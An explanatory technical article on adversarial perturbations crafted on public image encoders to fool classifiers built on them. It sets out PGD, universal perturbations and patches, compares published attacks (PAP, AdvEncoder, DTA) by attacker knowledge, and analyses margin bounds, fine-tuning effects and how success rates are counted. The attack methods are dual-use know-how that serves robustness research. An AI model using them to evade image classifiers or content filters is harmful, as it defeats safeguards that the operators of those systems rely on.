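# Adversarial perturbations crafted on public image encoders to fool unknown classifiers built on them

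## Public encoders, the classifiers built on them, and adversarial perturbations

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. The embedding doesn't classify the picture, so a developer who wants to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones adds a small component, the head, that turns the embedding into an answer. Training an encoder from scratch takes far more images and computing power than most such developers have, so many start from a pretrained encoder that someone else has published. Google released SimCLR, OpenAI released CLIP, and Meta released DINOv2. Anyone can download these encoders' weights, the millions of learned numbers that determine what a network computes.

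An attacker can also download a public encoder and, using only that encoder, compute small changes to an image's pixels that move the image's embedding far from its original position. Classifiers that other people built on the encoder may then give wrong answers, even though the attacker has never seen the classifiers, their labels or their training images. Researchers call this kind of attack downstream-agnostic. A downstream model is any model built on a pretrained encoder for a particular task. The attack's success depends heavily on what the developer did with the encoder after downloading it.

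### How an encoder learns to make embeddings

A colour photograph at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. An encoder passes them through many layers. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which is built on the convolutional network ResNet-50. The last layer of ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 feature maps over the whole image, leaving one number per map. A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into patches (196 if each is 16 by 16 pixels) and carries one vector per patch, called a token, from layer to layer.

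Embeddings are useful because images with similar content get embeddings that lie close together, so a simple head can draw boundaries between the groups. The individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything a person could name. Most public encoders learn to produce such embeddings without human labels, through self-supervised learning, in which both the training task and its correct answers come from the images. The main families of self-supervised methods differ in the task.

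SimCLR is the standard example of contrastive training. The training program makes two distorted copies of every image in a batch, by random cropping, colour changes and blurring. It then rewards the network for giving the two copies of one image similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss (the quantity that training lowers) is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

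Here z is the vector for a copy, sim is cosine similarity (1 for two vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones), τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every copy in the batch except i. With 8,192 images in a batch, each pair is contrasted with 16,382 copies of other images.

Negative-free training drops the comparison with other images. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known version, BYOL, in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. One network learns to predict the vector that a second network gives to a different distorted copy of the same image. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. Both networks could in principle minimize the prediction error by giving every image the same vector. Grill and colleagues never saw this happen, and they offer a hypothesis about why.

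Clustering methods compare the groups to which copies of an image are assigned. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduces SwAV, which matches each copy to a set of learned prototype vectors and trains the network to predict one copy's match from the other copy. SwAV spreads each batch evenly over the prototypes, which prevents the network from giving every image the same output.

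Redundancy reduction works on the embedding's individual numbers. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) correlates every number in one distorted copy's embedding with every number in the other copy's, across a batch, and pushes the correlations towards one for matching numbers and zero for all other pairs. This encourages each number to stay stable when the image is distorted, and different numbers to carry different information.

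Masked-image training, the method of *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), hides some of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them from the visible ones. Contrastive image-text training, the method behind CLIP, pairs each image with a caption instead of a second copy of the image. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for an image and another image's caption.

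Much of what is built for training is discarded afterwards. Chen and colleagues remove a small network between the encoder and the loss, and Grill and colleagues keep only one encoder from their two networks. Developers download the encoder that remains, which saves them from training their own. One training run took Zbontar and colleagues about 124 hours on 32 graphics processors. The distortions used in training are random, though, so an encoder that has learned to ignore random crops and colour shifts has not been trained on changes chosen to move the embedding most.

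### Three ways to build on an encoder

The downstream model that takes the least compute to train is a linear probe. The developer freezes the encoder's weights and trains a single linear layer on the embeddings. For ten classes and a 2,048-number embedding, that layer has 20,490 weights, against about 24 million in a ResNet-50. The loss in accuracy can be small. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Caron and colleagues reached 75.3% with a linear layer on their frozen ResNet-50, while the same network trained end to end on labels reaches 76.5%. A linear probe is also the most convenient target for an attacker, who can use the public encoder to compute exactly the embedding that the probe receives.

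Full fine-tuning trains all the encoder's weights together with the head on the downstream data, so none of them reliably keeps its public value. Developers have a strong reason to fine-tune some encoders. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, a linear probe reached 73.5% accuracy, and also training the last transformer block raised this to 81.0%. Training four or six blocks came close to full fine-tuning. Linear-probe and fine-tuning accuracies were largely uncorrelated across different design choices within masked-image training. An encoder with mediocre linear-probe accuracy can therefore be a popular starting point for fine-tuned models.

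Parameter-efficient fine-tuning keeps the encoder's original weights fixed and trains small added parts. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes LoRA as representing the updates to a transformer's attention weights as low-rank matrices. For example, a 768 by 768 attention matrix holds 589,824 weights. LoRA leaves them unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, such as 768 by 8 and 8 by 768, which together hold 12,288 weights. AdaptFormer adds small side branches, called adapters, parallel to the fully connected layers. Both methods change the embedding even though the public weights stay the same, because the added parts act inside the encoder.

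Papers on these attacks use "fine-tuning" loosely. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the victim can "fine-tune the linear layer or the pre-trained encoder", but fine-tuning only the linear layer is linear probing. A claim that an attack survives fine-tuning may therefore refer to a victim whose encoder never changed.

### Adversarial perturbations and the budget

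An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make a model err. If x is the image and δ the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. A perturbation budget ε (epsilon) limits the size of δ. In this literature, ε is nearly always the most that any single pixel value may change.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 10/255 lets each value change by up to ten steps, or about 4% of the range. A red value of 128 may end anywhere between 118 and 138. Even this small limit is useful to an attacker because all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image can change at once, each moving up or down independently.

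The limit on how much each pixel may change differs between papers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allowed ten steps out of 255, as did Zheng and colleagues. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) allowed 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly thirteen steps, or about a quarter more. The limit only approximates what people can see. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted it as a natural choice and left fuller measures of visual similarity to later research.

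### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks find δ by a method that Mądry and colleagues made standard, projected gradient descent (PGD). It reverses the usual roles in training. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower a loss; PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise one. Each step follows the rule

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

in which L is the loss, α the step size and Π the operation that brings the image back within the budget. The procedure runs as follows.

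1. Start from the original image plus random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
4. Move every value by the same small step in its own direction, ignoring how large its gradient is.
5. Push any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it, then return to step 2.

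With a budget of ten, the earlier red value of 128 can rise to at most 138. Random noise might start it at 133. Two upward steps of four would bring it to 137 and then 141, which is over the limit, so it would be set back to 138. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 134. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full size ε.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor local peaks, since a deep network's loss has many local peaks as the image varies. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs, the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will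 not find much higher peaks.

Mądry and colleagues' attacker had the victim's own network and the correct label, so it could compute the loss. An encoder outputs no label, so an attacker who has only the encoder needs a different loss. Zheng and colleagues lower the cosine similarity between the tokens of the clean image and those of the perturbed image. (Their printed update rule adds the gradient, which would raise the similarity; their stated aim requires subtracting it.) The random start is essential here. An unperturbed image has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, which is the maximum, and the gradient is zero at a smooth maximum, so PGD would have no direction for its first step. Mądry and colleagues' evidence also supports less here than in their own setting. PGD may be very good at lowering the similarity, but low similarity on the encoder is only a proxy for a wrong answer from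 a head that the attacker has never seen.

### Universal perturbations, per-image perturbations and patches

PGD as described produces a per-image perturbation, a pattern made for one image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that such patterns exist for ordinary classifiers. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would move that image across the classifier's nearest decision boundary, adds it to the pattern, and cuts the result back to fit the budget. It makes several passes through the set until the pattern changes enough of the labels.

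The patterns, computed from 10,000 images with a budget of ten steps, changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. For one of the networks, GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images worked on more than 30%. But computing each pattern required the decision boundaries of the network under attack, which an attacker who has only an encoder does not have.

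An attacker can prepare a universal pattern long before the attack and apply it with one addition per pixel value. A per-image pattern can exploit the particular image, but the attacker has to run PGD on each one. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a middle way in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* by training a generator, a second network that takes in an image and outputs a pattern for it in one pass.

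An adversarial patch replaces the pixels in a small area with any values the attacker chooses, instead of adding to every pixel in the image. Zhou and colleagues, who make both patches and universal perturbations, point out that a patch is plainly visible but easier to use in the physical world, where nobody can adjust every pixel that a camera records. The budget ε does not apply to patches, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of perturbations.

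### What the attacker knows

The attacks on encoders build on the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. In 2022 Ban and Dong computed perturbations on the pretrained encoder instead of a finished classifier, and used these patterns, which they call PAPs, against models that developers had fine-tuned from that encoder. Zhou and colleagues, who describe PAP as concurrent work, followed in 2023 with AdvEncoder, which does not need the encoder's pretraining images. Both attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In 2026 Lei and colleagues published a targeted version, which aims to make the classifier give every image the same label as a picture the attacker chose beforehand. The Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA), published by Zheng and colleagues in 2024, returned to computing a separate pattern for each image, but had to assume a more capable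 attacker.

| What the attacker has | PAP (Ban and Dong) | AdvEncoder (Zhou and colleagues) | DTA (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The encoder's pretraining images | Yes | No | Not needed |
| The victim's image, before the attack | No | No | Yes |
| The downstream task and its labels | No | No | Not used |
| The head | No | No | No |
| The fine-tuned weights | No | No | No |

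PAP and AdvEncoder address the strict version of the problem, in which the attacker has no downstream images. Ban and Dong note that such an attacker can make the pattern before the victim has fine-tuned the encoder. DTA's looser version is realistic when the attacker supplies the picture, because someone who uploads a photograph to get it past a content filter already has it. Someone who wants to disturb a stream of other people's pictures usually does not have them, and needs a universal pattern.

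The strict attackers still need images to compute perturbations on, and their choice of images can give them information they are supposed to lack. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker's dataset is unrelated to both the encoder's pretraining data and the victim's data. However, their default attacker's dataset, CIFAR10, is also the downstream dataset in one of their settings, and in another both datasets are ImageNet. The settings in which the two datasets differ test the assumption better. Ban and Dong compute on ImageNet, the encoders' pretraining data. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) distinguishes attackers who have the pretraining data, such as the encoder's provider or its affiliates, from all others, who have only an unrelated surrogate dataset.

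The developer's position has changed little since. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that defenders cannot control how the encoder was pretrained and do not know what data was used, but fully control fine-tuning and can freely change the structure of the downstream model.

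## Why moving an embedding can mislead a classifier the attacker has never seen

An attacker who moves the embedding from a frozen encoder changes the head's input without knowing the head. Whether the classifier's prediction also changes depends on the direction the embedding moves, and for a linear probe there is an exact formula for this.

### The margin condition

A linear head has one weight vector for each class. To score class i, it multiplies each number in the embedding z by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, so the score is wᵢ · z + bᵢ. The class with the highest score is the answer. If that is class i, its lead over another class j, called the margin, is

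m = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · z + bᵢ − bⱼ

A perturbation moves the embedding from z to z + d. The score of class i changes by wᵢ · d and the score of class j by wⱼ · d, while the constants stay the same. Class j therefore overtakes class i exactly when

(wⱼ − wᵢ) · d > m

The left-hand side is the shift's projection on the difference between the two weight vectors, multiplied by the length of that difference. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) derive the same condition in proving one of their theorems in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. With more than two classes, the prediction changes from i as soon as any other class meets the condition, and the class with the highest score becomes the new prediction.

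This derivation is exact. The attacker can compute d from the public encoder, but only the developer knows the classifier's weights and the margin.

For example, suppose an embedding has three numbers and a photograph of a cat has the embedding (2, 0, 0). The head's weights are (1, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 1, 0) for dog, with no constants. The cat score is 2 and the dog score is 0, so the margin is 2. The dog weights minus the cat weights are (−1, 1, 0).

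| Shift | Length of shift | Cosine similarity to the original | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 0.37 | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 1.00 | 7 | 0 | Cat |
| (−1.5, 1, 0) | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | Dog |

The shift (0, 0, 5) leaves the classifier's scores unchanged, because neither class has any weight on the third number. The shift (5, 0, 0) makes the classifier more confident that the picture shows a cat. The shift (−1.5, 1, 0) is just over a third as long as either of these, but it changes the classifier's answer because its dot product with (−1, 1, 0) is 2.5, which exceeds the margin of 2. No shift shorter than about 1.41, the margin divided by the length of (−1, 1, 0), can change the answer.

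The condition is exact only for a linear head. In a head with several layers, the scores are a nonlinear function of the embedding, so a slope that depends on the embedding replaces the fixed difference between weight vectors. The condition then holds approximately for small shifts, but these attacks try to produce large ones. The condition also covers only heads whose only input is the embedding. A segmentation head, which labels every region of a picture, may also use the vectors for individual patches, and d would then describe only part of its input.

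### Distance as a proxy

An attacker who doesn't know the head's weights usually tries to move the embedding as far as possible, or to lower its cosine similarity to the original. In the example, the harmless shift (0, 0, 5) is larger by both measures than the shift that changes the answer.

Zhou and colleagues plotted a SimCLR encoder's embeddings before and after an attack and found that a large perturbation may only move an image around inside its own class. The plots compress the embeddings into two dimensions, which distorts distances, so they illustrate the problem without measuring how common it is. Zhou and colleagues also write the attacker's two aims, changing the embedding and changing the downstream answer, as separate formulas. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) makes the same distinction in its tests of DINO and DINOv2, using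 one attack on the embedding and others on finished models for classification, segmentation and depth estimation.

Moving an embedding a long way in a random direction would be a poor attack. In an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the component of a random shift along any fixed direction is typically about 1/45 of the shift's length (one over the square root of 2,048). A random shift would therefore need to be about 45 times as long as a perfectly aimed one to close the margin between two given classes. A poorly aimed shift is more likely to succeed against a classifier with 1,000 classes than against one with two, because any of the 999 other classes can outscore the original one.

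Distance is a better proxy when the embedding moves in directions in which the victim's own images differ. Training a linear head repeatedly adds multiples of the training images' embeddings to its weight vectors, so if those embeddings have no component in some direction, the head gains no weight there and keeps only what remains of its random starting weights. The third number in the example was such a direction.

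Contrastive training pushes the embeddings of different images apart, so it's plausible that the directions in which a public encoder's output varies strongly are also useful to many classifiers built on it. This is a reason to expect that moving an embedding will mislead an unseen classifier, but it isn't proof, because some tasks use only a few of those directions. For example, a classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes may give the same answer after a perturbation moves a cat's embedding to where dogs' embeddings lie.

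### Matching another image's embedding

The attacker can also choose a second image x′ and try to give the attacked image the same embedding. Write g for the encoder and h for the head. If g(x + δ) = g(x′), then

h(g(x + δ)) = h(g(x′))

for every function h. The head may be linear or a deep network, and the developer may train it on any task. It receives identical inputs for the two pictures, so it must treat them alike, and no further training of the head can separate them. Lei and colleagues' targeted attack relies on this principle.

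The equality holds only if the encoder is frozen and the head is deterministic and receives only the embedding. The developer's software must also resize and crop the images as the attacker assumed. Even then, the classifier may not make an error. If x′ is another photograph of a cat, a correct classifier will still output "cat".

An exact match may also be impossible within the perturbation budget. A 224 by 224 image has about 73 adjustable values for every number in a ResNet-50 embedding, which would usually let the attacker move the embedding slightly in any direction if there were no budget. The budget limits how far the embedding can move, and rounding pixel values to whole numbers adds an error.

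Attacks therefore match the embeddings only approximately. Let r = g(x + δ) − g(x′) be the remaining difference, and suppose a linear head assigns x′ to class k. The head also assigns the attacked image to k if, for every other class j, (wⱼ − wₖ) · r is smaller than the margin of k over j at x′. This is the earlier margin condition applied around x′ instead of x.

In the three-number example, suppose x′ is a dog with the embedding (0, 2, 0). Its margin is 2, so the classifier is guaranteed to answer "dog" if the remaining difference r is shorter than 1.41. The cat's embedding is 2.83 away, so an attacker who moves it straight towards the dog's has to cover only slightly more than half the distance. If x′ had the embedding (1, 1.2, 0) instead, its margin would be 0.2 and the guarantee would hold only if r were shorter than 0.14. The attacker can measure r on the public encoder but cannot tell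 whether it is short enough for the guarantee, because the margin at x′ depends on the unknown head.

### Bounds on the classifier from the robustness of the encoder

Nern and colleagues turned the margin condition into guarantees for classifiers with a linear head. For any set of n images they prove that

(average rise in loss under attack) / (L · C) ≤ (1/n) Σ max ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖

The maximum is over all perturbations within the budget. C is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the scores, which is 2 for the standard classification loss, and L measures the size of the head's weights. Nern and colleagues call the right-hand side the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score. It is the average of the largest shifts the budget allows, and computing it requires no labels or head. A version of the theorem for all images from a distribution adds a sampling error and also assumes that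 the loss has an upper limit and that the n images are independent samples.

Their other theorem gives a bound for a single image. For each rival class, the margin is divided by the length of the difference between the weight vectors of the predicted class and the rival, and the bound is the smallest result. If the embedding can shift no farther than this, the classifier's answer cannot change. For the cat in the example, the bound is 1.41.

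Both theorems prove that a classifier is safe when the shift is small. An attacker would want a large shift to guarantee an error, but it doesn't, as the shift (0, 0, 5) shows. The theorems do imply that an attack on a linear probe can succeed only if the shift has at least a certain length.

Nern and colleagues measured the gap with two encoders that had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). They trained linear heads on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of natural scenes and buildings). The budget was 8/255 for the encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 1/255 for the one pretrained on ImageNet.

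| Encoder's pretraining data | Downstream images | AS score | Scaled rise in loss | Images that met the single-image criterion | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.09 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.08 | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.11 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.33 | 0% | 0% |
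| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.05 | 56.2% | 85.3% |

The loss always rose by less than the bound allowed, but the bound was 12 to 55 times too high. Every image that met the single-image criterion kept its answer under attack, as did many that did not meet it. For the ImageNet encoder, attacks did more damage on datasets with a larger AS score. For the CIFAR-100 encoder, the score was twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on Intel Image, but robust accuracy was almost the same. Distance was thus informative for large differences but not for moderate ones. Nern and colleagues estimated the largest shifts with PGD, which can miss the true maximum, so meeting the criterion here is evidence of safety but not a strict certificate.

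They also found that penalizing large weights in the head reduced the rise in loss. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the unscaled rise fell from 0.74 to 0.46. A smaller rise need not mean fewer wrong answers, because halving every weight and constant in a linear head halves both sides of the margin condition and leaves every answer unchanged.

A theorem by Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, runs in the direction an attacker needs. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let I be the least information that the embeddings reveal about the images when an attacker may perturb the images within the budget. If the task has K equally common classes, then every downstream classifier has an error rate under attack of at least

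1 − (I + log 2) / log K

This formula does not include the head. If an attack removes enough information from the embedding, the same attacked images will cause errors in every possible head.

Zhu and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the ten final scores as the embedding. In standard models, the worst-case information was close to zero, so the bound limits accuracy under attack to about 30%. The measured accuracy was close to zero. For their best adversarially trained model, the worst-case information was 1.08, which gives a limit of 77%. The measured accuracy for such models was around 50%.

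The theorem is much less useful for large embeddings and for tasks with few classes. With two classes, its lower bound on the error is never above zero, so it does not rule out a perfect classifier. With ten classes, the information I must fall below about 1.6 before the bound rises above zero, and an embedding of 2,048 numbers can carry far more information than that. The bound also does not reflect a very effective kind of attack. If an attacker could swap the embeddings of all cats and dogs, every head that separates the two would fail, but the embeddings would carry as much information about the images as before.

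In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested how much a head can compensate for a vulnerable encoder. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a small two-layer head on a standard encoder had a clean accuracy of 58.8% and a robust accuracy of 0.2%. Adversarial training of the head alone raised robust accuracy to 15.1% but halved clean accuracy to 29.8%. Training both the encoder and the head for robustness gave a robust accuracy of 31.5% and a clean accuracy of 52.3%. The attack in these tests had access to the whole classifier, not just the encoder.

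Later theoretical studies relax the assumption of a linear head or explain where an encoder's robustness comes from. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows any head for which the loss can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of movement in the embedding. It proves that the average loss under attack is at most the clean loss plus that amount times the average embedding shift. It then replaces the shift with a contrastive loss that compares clean and attacked images, a step the paper partly describes as informal. The explicit formula also needs the similarities in the contrastive loss to be non-negative on average, which the paper does not list as an assumption. Like Nern and colleagues' theorems, the result limits the damage when the shift is small.

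*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyzes a simplified network whose data are combinations of a few hidden features. It proves that some encoders that are optimal on clean data give downstream models that are not robust, though not that every encoder trained on clean data does so. It also proves that, in this setting, an adversarially trained encoder in which each neuron responds to a single feature passes its robustness on to downstream models.

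*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a similar contrast in transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input. Robustness from adversarial pretraining transfers to unseen tasks, while standard pretraining cannot reach optimal robustness even with unlimited tasks and examples. The results are for linear models on artificial data, so they support the general idea more than any prediction about CLIP or DINOv2.

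### When the developer fine-tunes the encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights from θ to θ + Δ. The attacker knows θ but not Δ. If Δ is small, a first-order expansion approximates the victim's embedding of any image u:

g(u; θ + Δ) ≈ g(u; θ) + J(u) Δ

J(u) is the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each number of the embedding per unit of change in each weight. Subtracting the expansion at the clean image from the expansion at the attacked image gives the shift inside the victim's encoder:

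victim's shift ≈ d + [J(x + δ) − J(x)] Δ

The attacker can compute d, and in principle the bracket, because both depend only on the public weights and the images. The attacker can't compute the product of the bracket with Δ, because Δ depends on the developer's data and training. As with a frozen encoder, the attacker also doesn't know the victim's margin or weight vectors.

If fine-tuning moves the clean and attacked embeddings by the same vector, the bracket is zero and the victim's shift is still d. Fine-tuning can therefore move every embedding a long way without stopping the attack. It weakens the attack when it moves the attacked embedding relative to the clean one in a direction that reduces the projection.

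In the three-number example, the shift (−1.5, 1, 0) exceeded the margin of 2 by only 0.5. Suppose the head stays the same and the unknown product is (0.6, 0, 0), a third as long as the shift. The total is then (−0.9, 1, 0). Its dot product with (−1, 1, 0) is 1.9, which is below the margin, so the answer remains "cat". An unknown product of (−0.6, 0, 0) would have strengthened the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the sign can only try to make d large enough to exceed the margin even if the unknown product works against it.

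The same reasoning covers LoRA, where Δ is the product of the thin matrices. For added branches such as AdaptFormer's, one can treat the branch as part of the original encoder with an output of zero. The expansion becomes less accurate as Δ grows, so it may no longer describe the encoder after long fine-tuning.

An unknown Δ also affects the attacker's search for a perturbation, because PGD follows the gradient of the public encoder, which points in a different direction from the victim's. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in pictures. The paper treats the encoder as a chain of modules, each with an unknown weight update, and shows that the attacker's steps inevitably deviate from the best direction. Its attack adds noise to the gradient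 calculation to imitate this uncertainty.

*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) gives a related theorem for video models, with separate cases for a fine-tuned encoder and for a frozen encoder with a new head. *TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on how well attacks transfer between two models in general, and uses them to train sets of models with more diverse gradients, so that fewer attacks transfer.

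Nern and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning can change a public encoder. On CIFAR-10, the AS score of their CIFAR-100 encoder rose from 0.98 to 8.93 after full fine-tuning. On Fashion-MNIST, the score of their ImageNet encoder fell from 53.2 to 9.0. The score before fine-tuning did not predict robustness afterwards. They computed the attacks on each fine-tuned model itself, so these figures do not measure how well a perturbation crafted on the public encoder transfers.

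Fine-tuning can also create weaknesses that the public encoder doesn't have. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) models a linear classifier with frozen weights plus a learned update, on data with d weakly informative features. If all the weights are trainable, the classifier can reach 99% accuracy when each feature's average differs from zero by only about 2.33/√(2d) standard deviations. With 10,000 features, that is 0.016 standard deviations, so tiny changes to many features can reverse its prediction. An attacker who has only the public encoder has no direct way to find the features that the update added.

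*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (Huan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave an early version of the transfer argument, with a simpler link between the public and fine-tuned models. It supposed that each score in a fine-tuned classifier may be a weighted sum of the public classifier's scores. If that were exactly true, the public scores would act as a frozen embedding, and the margin condition would apply with unknown weights.

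Huan and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, within a budget of 10/255, on four public ImageNet classifiers. They then attacked models fine-tuned from these classifiers on three datasets. The perturbations changed 22% to 30% of the predicted labels, and the models misclassified 8% to 15% of clean images. The perturbations could have changed so few labels because the weighted-sum assumption fails, or because the attack moved the scores in directions that mattered little to the fine-tuned models. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

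## What a reported attack success rate counts

Huan and colleagues judged their perturbations by the share of predicted labels that changed. Most later papers on public encoders instead report an "attack success rate", which they calculate in different ways. The choice of calculation can change the reported rate more than switching from one attack to another.

### One attack, six measures

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 images into ten equally common classes. It gets 650 right before an attack and 300 right afterwards, and no wrong answer becomes right. The table gives the usual measures for this attack, for no attack, and for an attack that makes the classifier give every image the same label.

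| Measure | Definition | No attack | 650 right, then 300 | Same label for every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | Share of attacked images that it gets right | 65% | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy drop | Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy | 0 points | 35 points | 55 points |
| Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy | 0% | 54% | 85% |
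| Share of predictions changed | Share of images whose label differs from the one they had before the attack | 0% | 35% to 70% | About 90% |
| Targeted fooling rate | Share of attacked images that receive the label the attacker chose | About 10% | 0% to 80% | 100% if it is the chosen label |

The last two measures cannot be calculated from accuracy figures alone. The attack in the example must change 350 right answers into wrong ones. It may also replace one wrong label with another on any of the 350 images the classifier already got wrong, which raises the share of predictions changed without affecting accuracy. The targeted fooling rate depends on which wrong labels the images receive.

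If the attack corrects no wrong answers, the relative loss equals the share of originally right answers that it makes wrong. Real attacks correct a few mistakes by accident. If 20 of the 300 right answers at the end were wrong at the start, the attack has made 370 of the 650 originally right answers wrong, or 57%, although the relative loss is still 54%.

The choice of measure matters little when clean accuracy is high. In one test by Ban and Dong, on the ten-class photograph set STL10, accuracy fell from about 97% to 28.96%, which gives an error rate of 71% and a relative loss of 70%. The measures differ more on harder tasks, where the classifier makes many mistakes without any attack.

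### Error rates that include ordinary mistakes

Zheng and colleagues define DTA's success rate as the proportion of all downstream test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack. Ban and Dong measure PAP the same way, although their formula for the attacker's goal refers to changed predictions. Because this measure includes images the classifier already got wrong, a perturbation of zero has a success rate equal to the clean error rate.

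That baseline can be large. On FGVC, a set of aircraft photographs in 100 classes, a model that Zheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned from a masked-image encoder (MAE) gets 51.76% of the clean images wrong. When they ran PAP against a similar model built on DINO, a self-supervised encoder from Meta, the attack's success rate was 49.71%, slightly lower than the MAE model's error rate with no attack. The DINO model gets 34.14% of clean images wrong, so PAP lowered its accuracy by about 16 points, a relative loss of 24%.

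Across Zheng and colleagues' ten datasets, PAP's attack success rate averaged 23.02% against the fully fine-tuned DINO models. Those models' clean error rate averages 11.7%, so about half of the success rate consists of mistakes they made anyway. Readers can work this out because the paper gives every model's clean accuracy. The defence experiment reports robust accuracy instead of attack success rate, so there a higher number means a weaker attack.

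### What AdvEncoder's rate could be

Zhou and colleagues name two measures for AdvEncoder. "Malicious accuracy", or robust accuracy, is the accuracy on attacked images. Their main classification results use the other, ASR, which they explain only as "the attack success rate". The published figures rule out some possible definitions of ASR.

The reported attack success rate cannot be the classifier's error rate on perturbed images. NAG, one of the older attacks in the comparison, has a success rate of 6.76% against an STL10 classifier built on a SimCLR encoder, but that classifier gets 37.5% of clean images wrong. If 6.76% were an error rate, the perturbation would have corrected most of the classifier's mistakes.

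AdvEncoder's success rate cannot be an accuracy drop either. Its patch reaches 89.42% against the same classifier, whose clean accuracy is 62.49%, and no attack can lower accuracy by more than its starting value.

Net relative loss also fits poorly. Zhou and colleagues computed four patches, each from a different attacker's dataset, and tested them on a CIFAR10 classifier built on an encoder trained with DeepCluster v2, a clustering method. All four have a success rate of exactly 90.88%, which is hard to explain unless each patch made the classifier give nearly every image the same label. Accuracy would then have fallen from 90.59% to 10%, a relative loss of 88.96%, below the reported rate.

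The reported rate could still be either the share of predictions that changed or the share of correct predictions that became wrong. The first is more likely because it matches the formula Zhou and colleagues give for the attacker's goal, but this is not certain from the paper.

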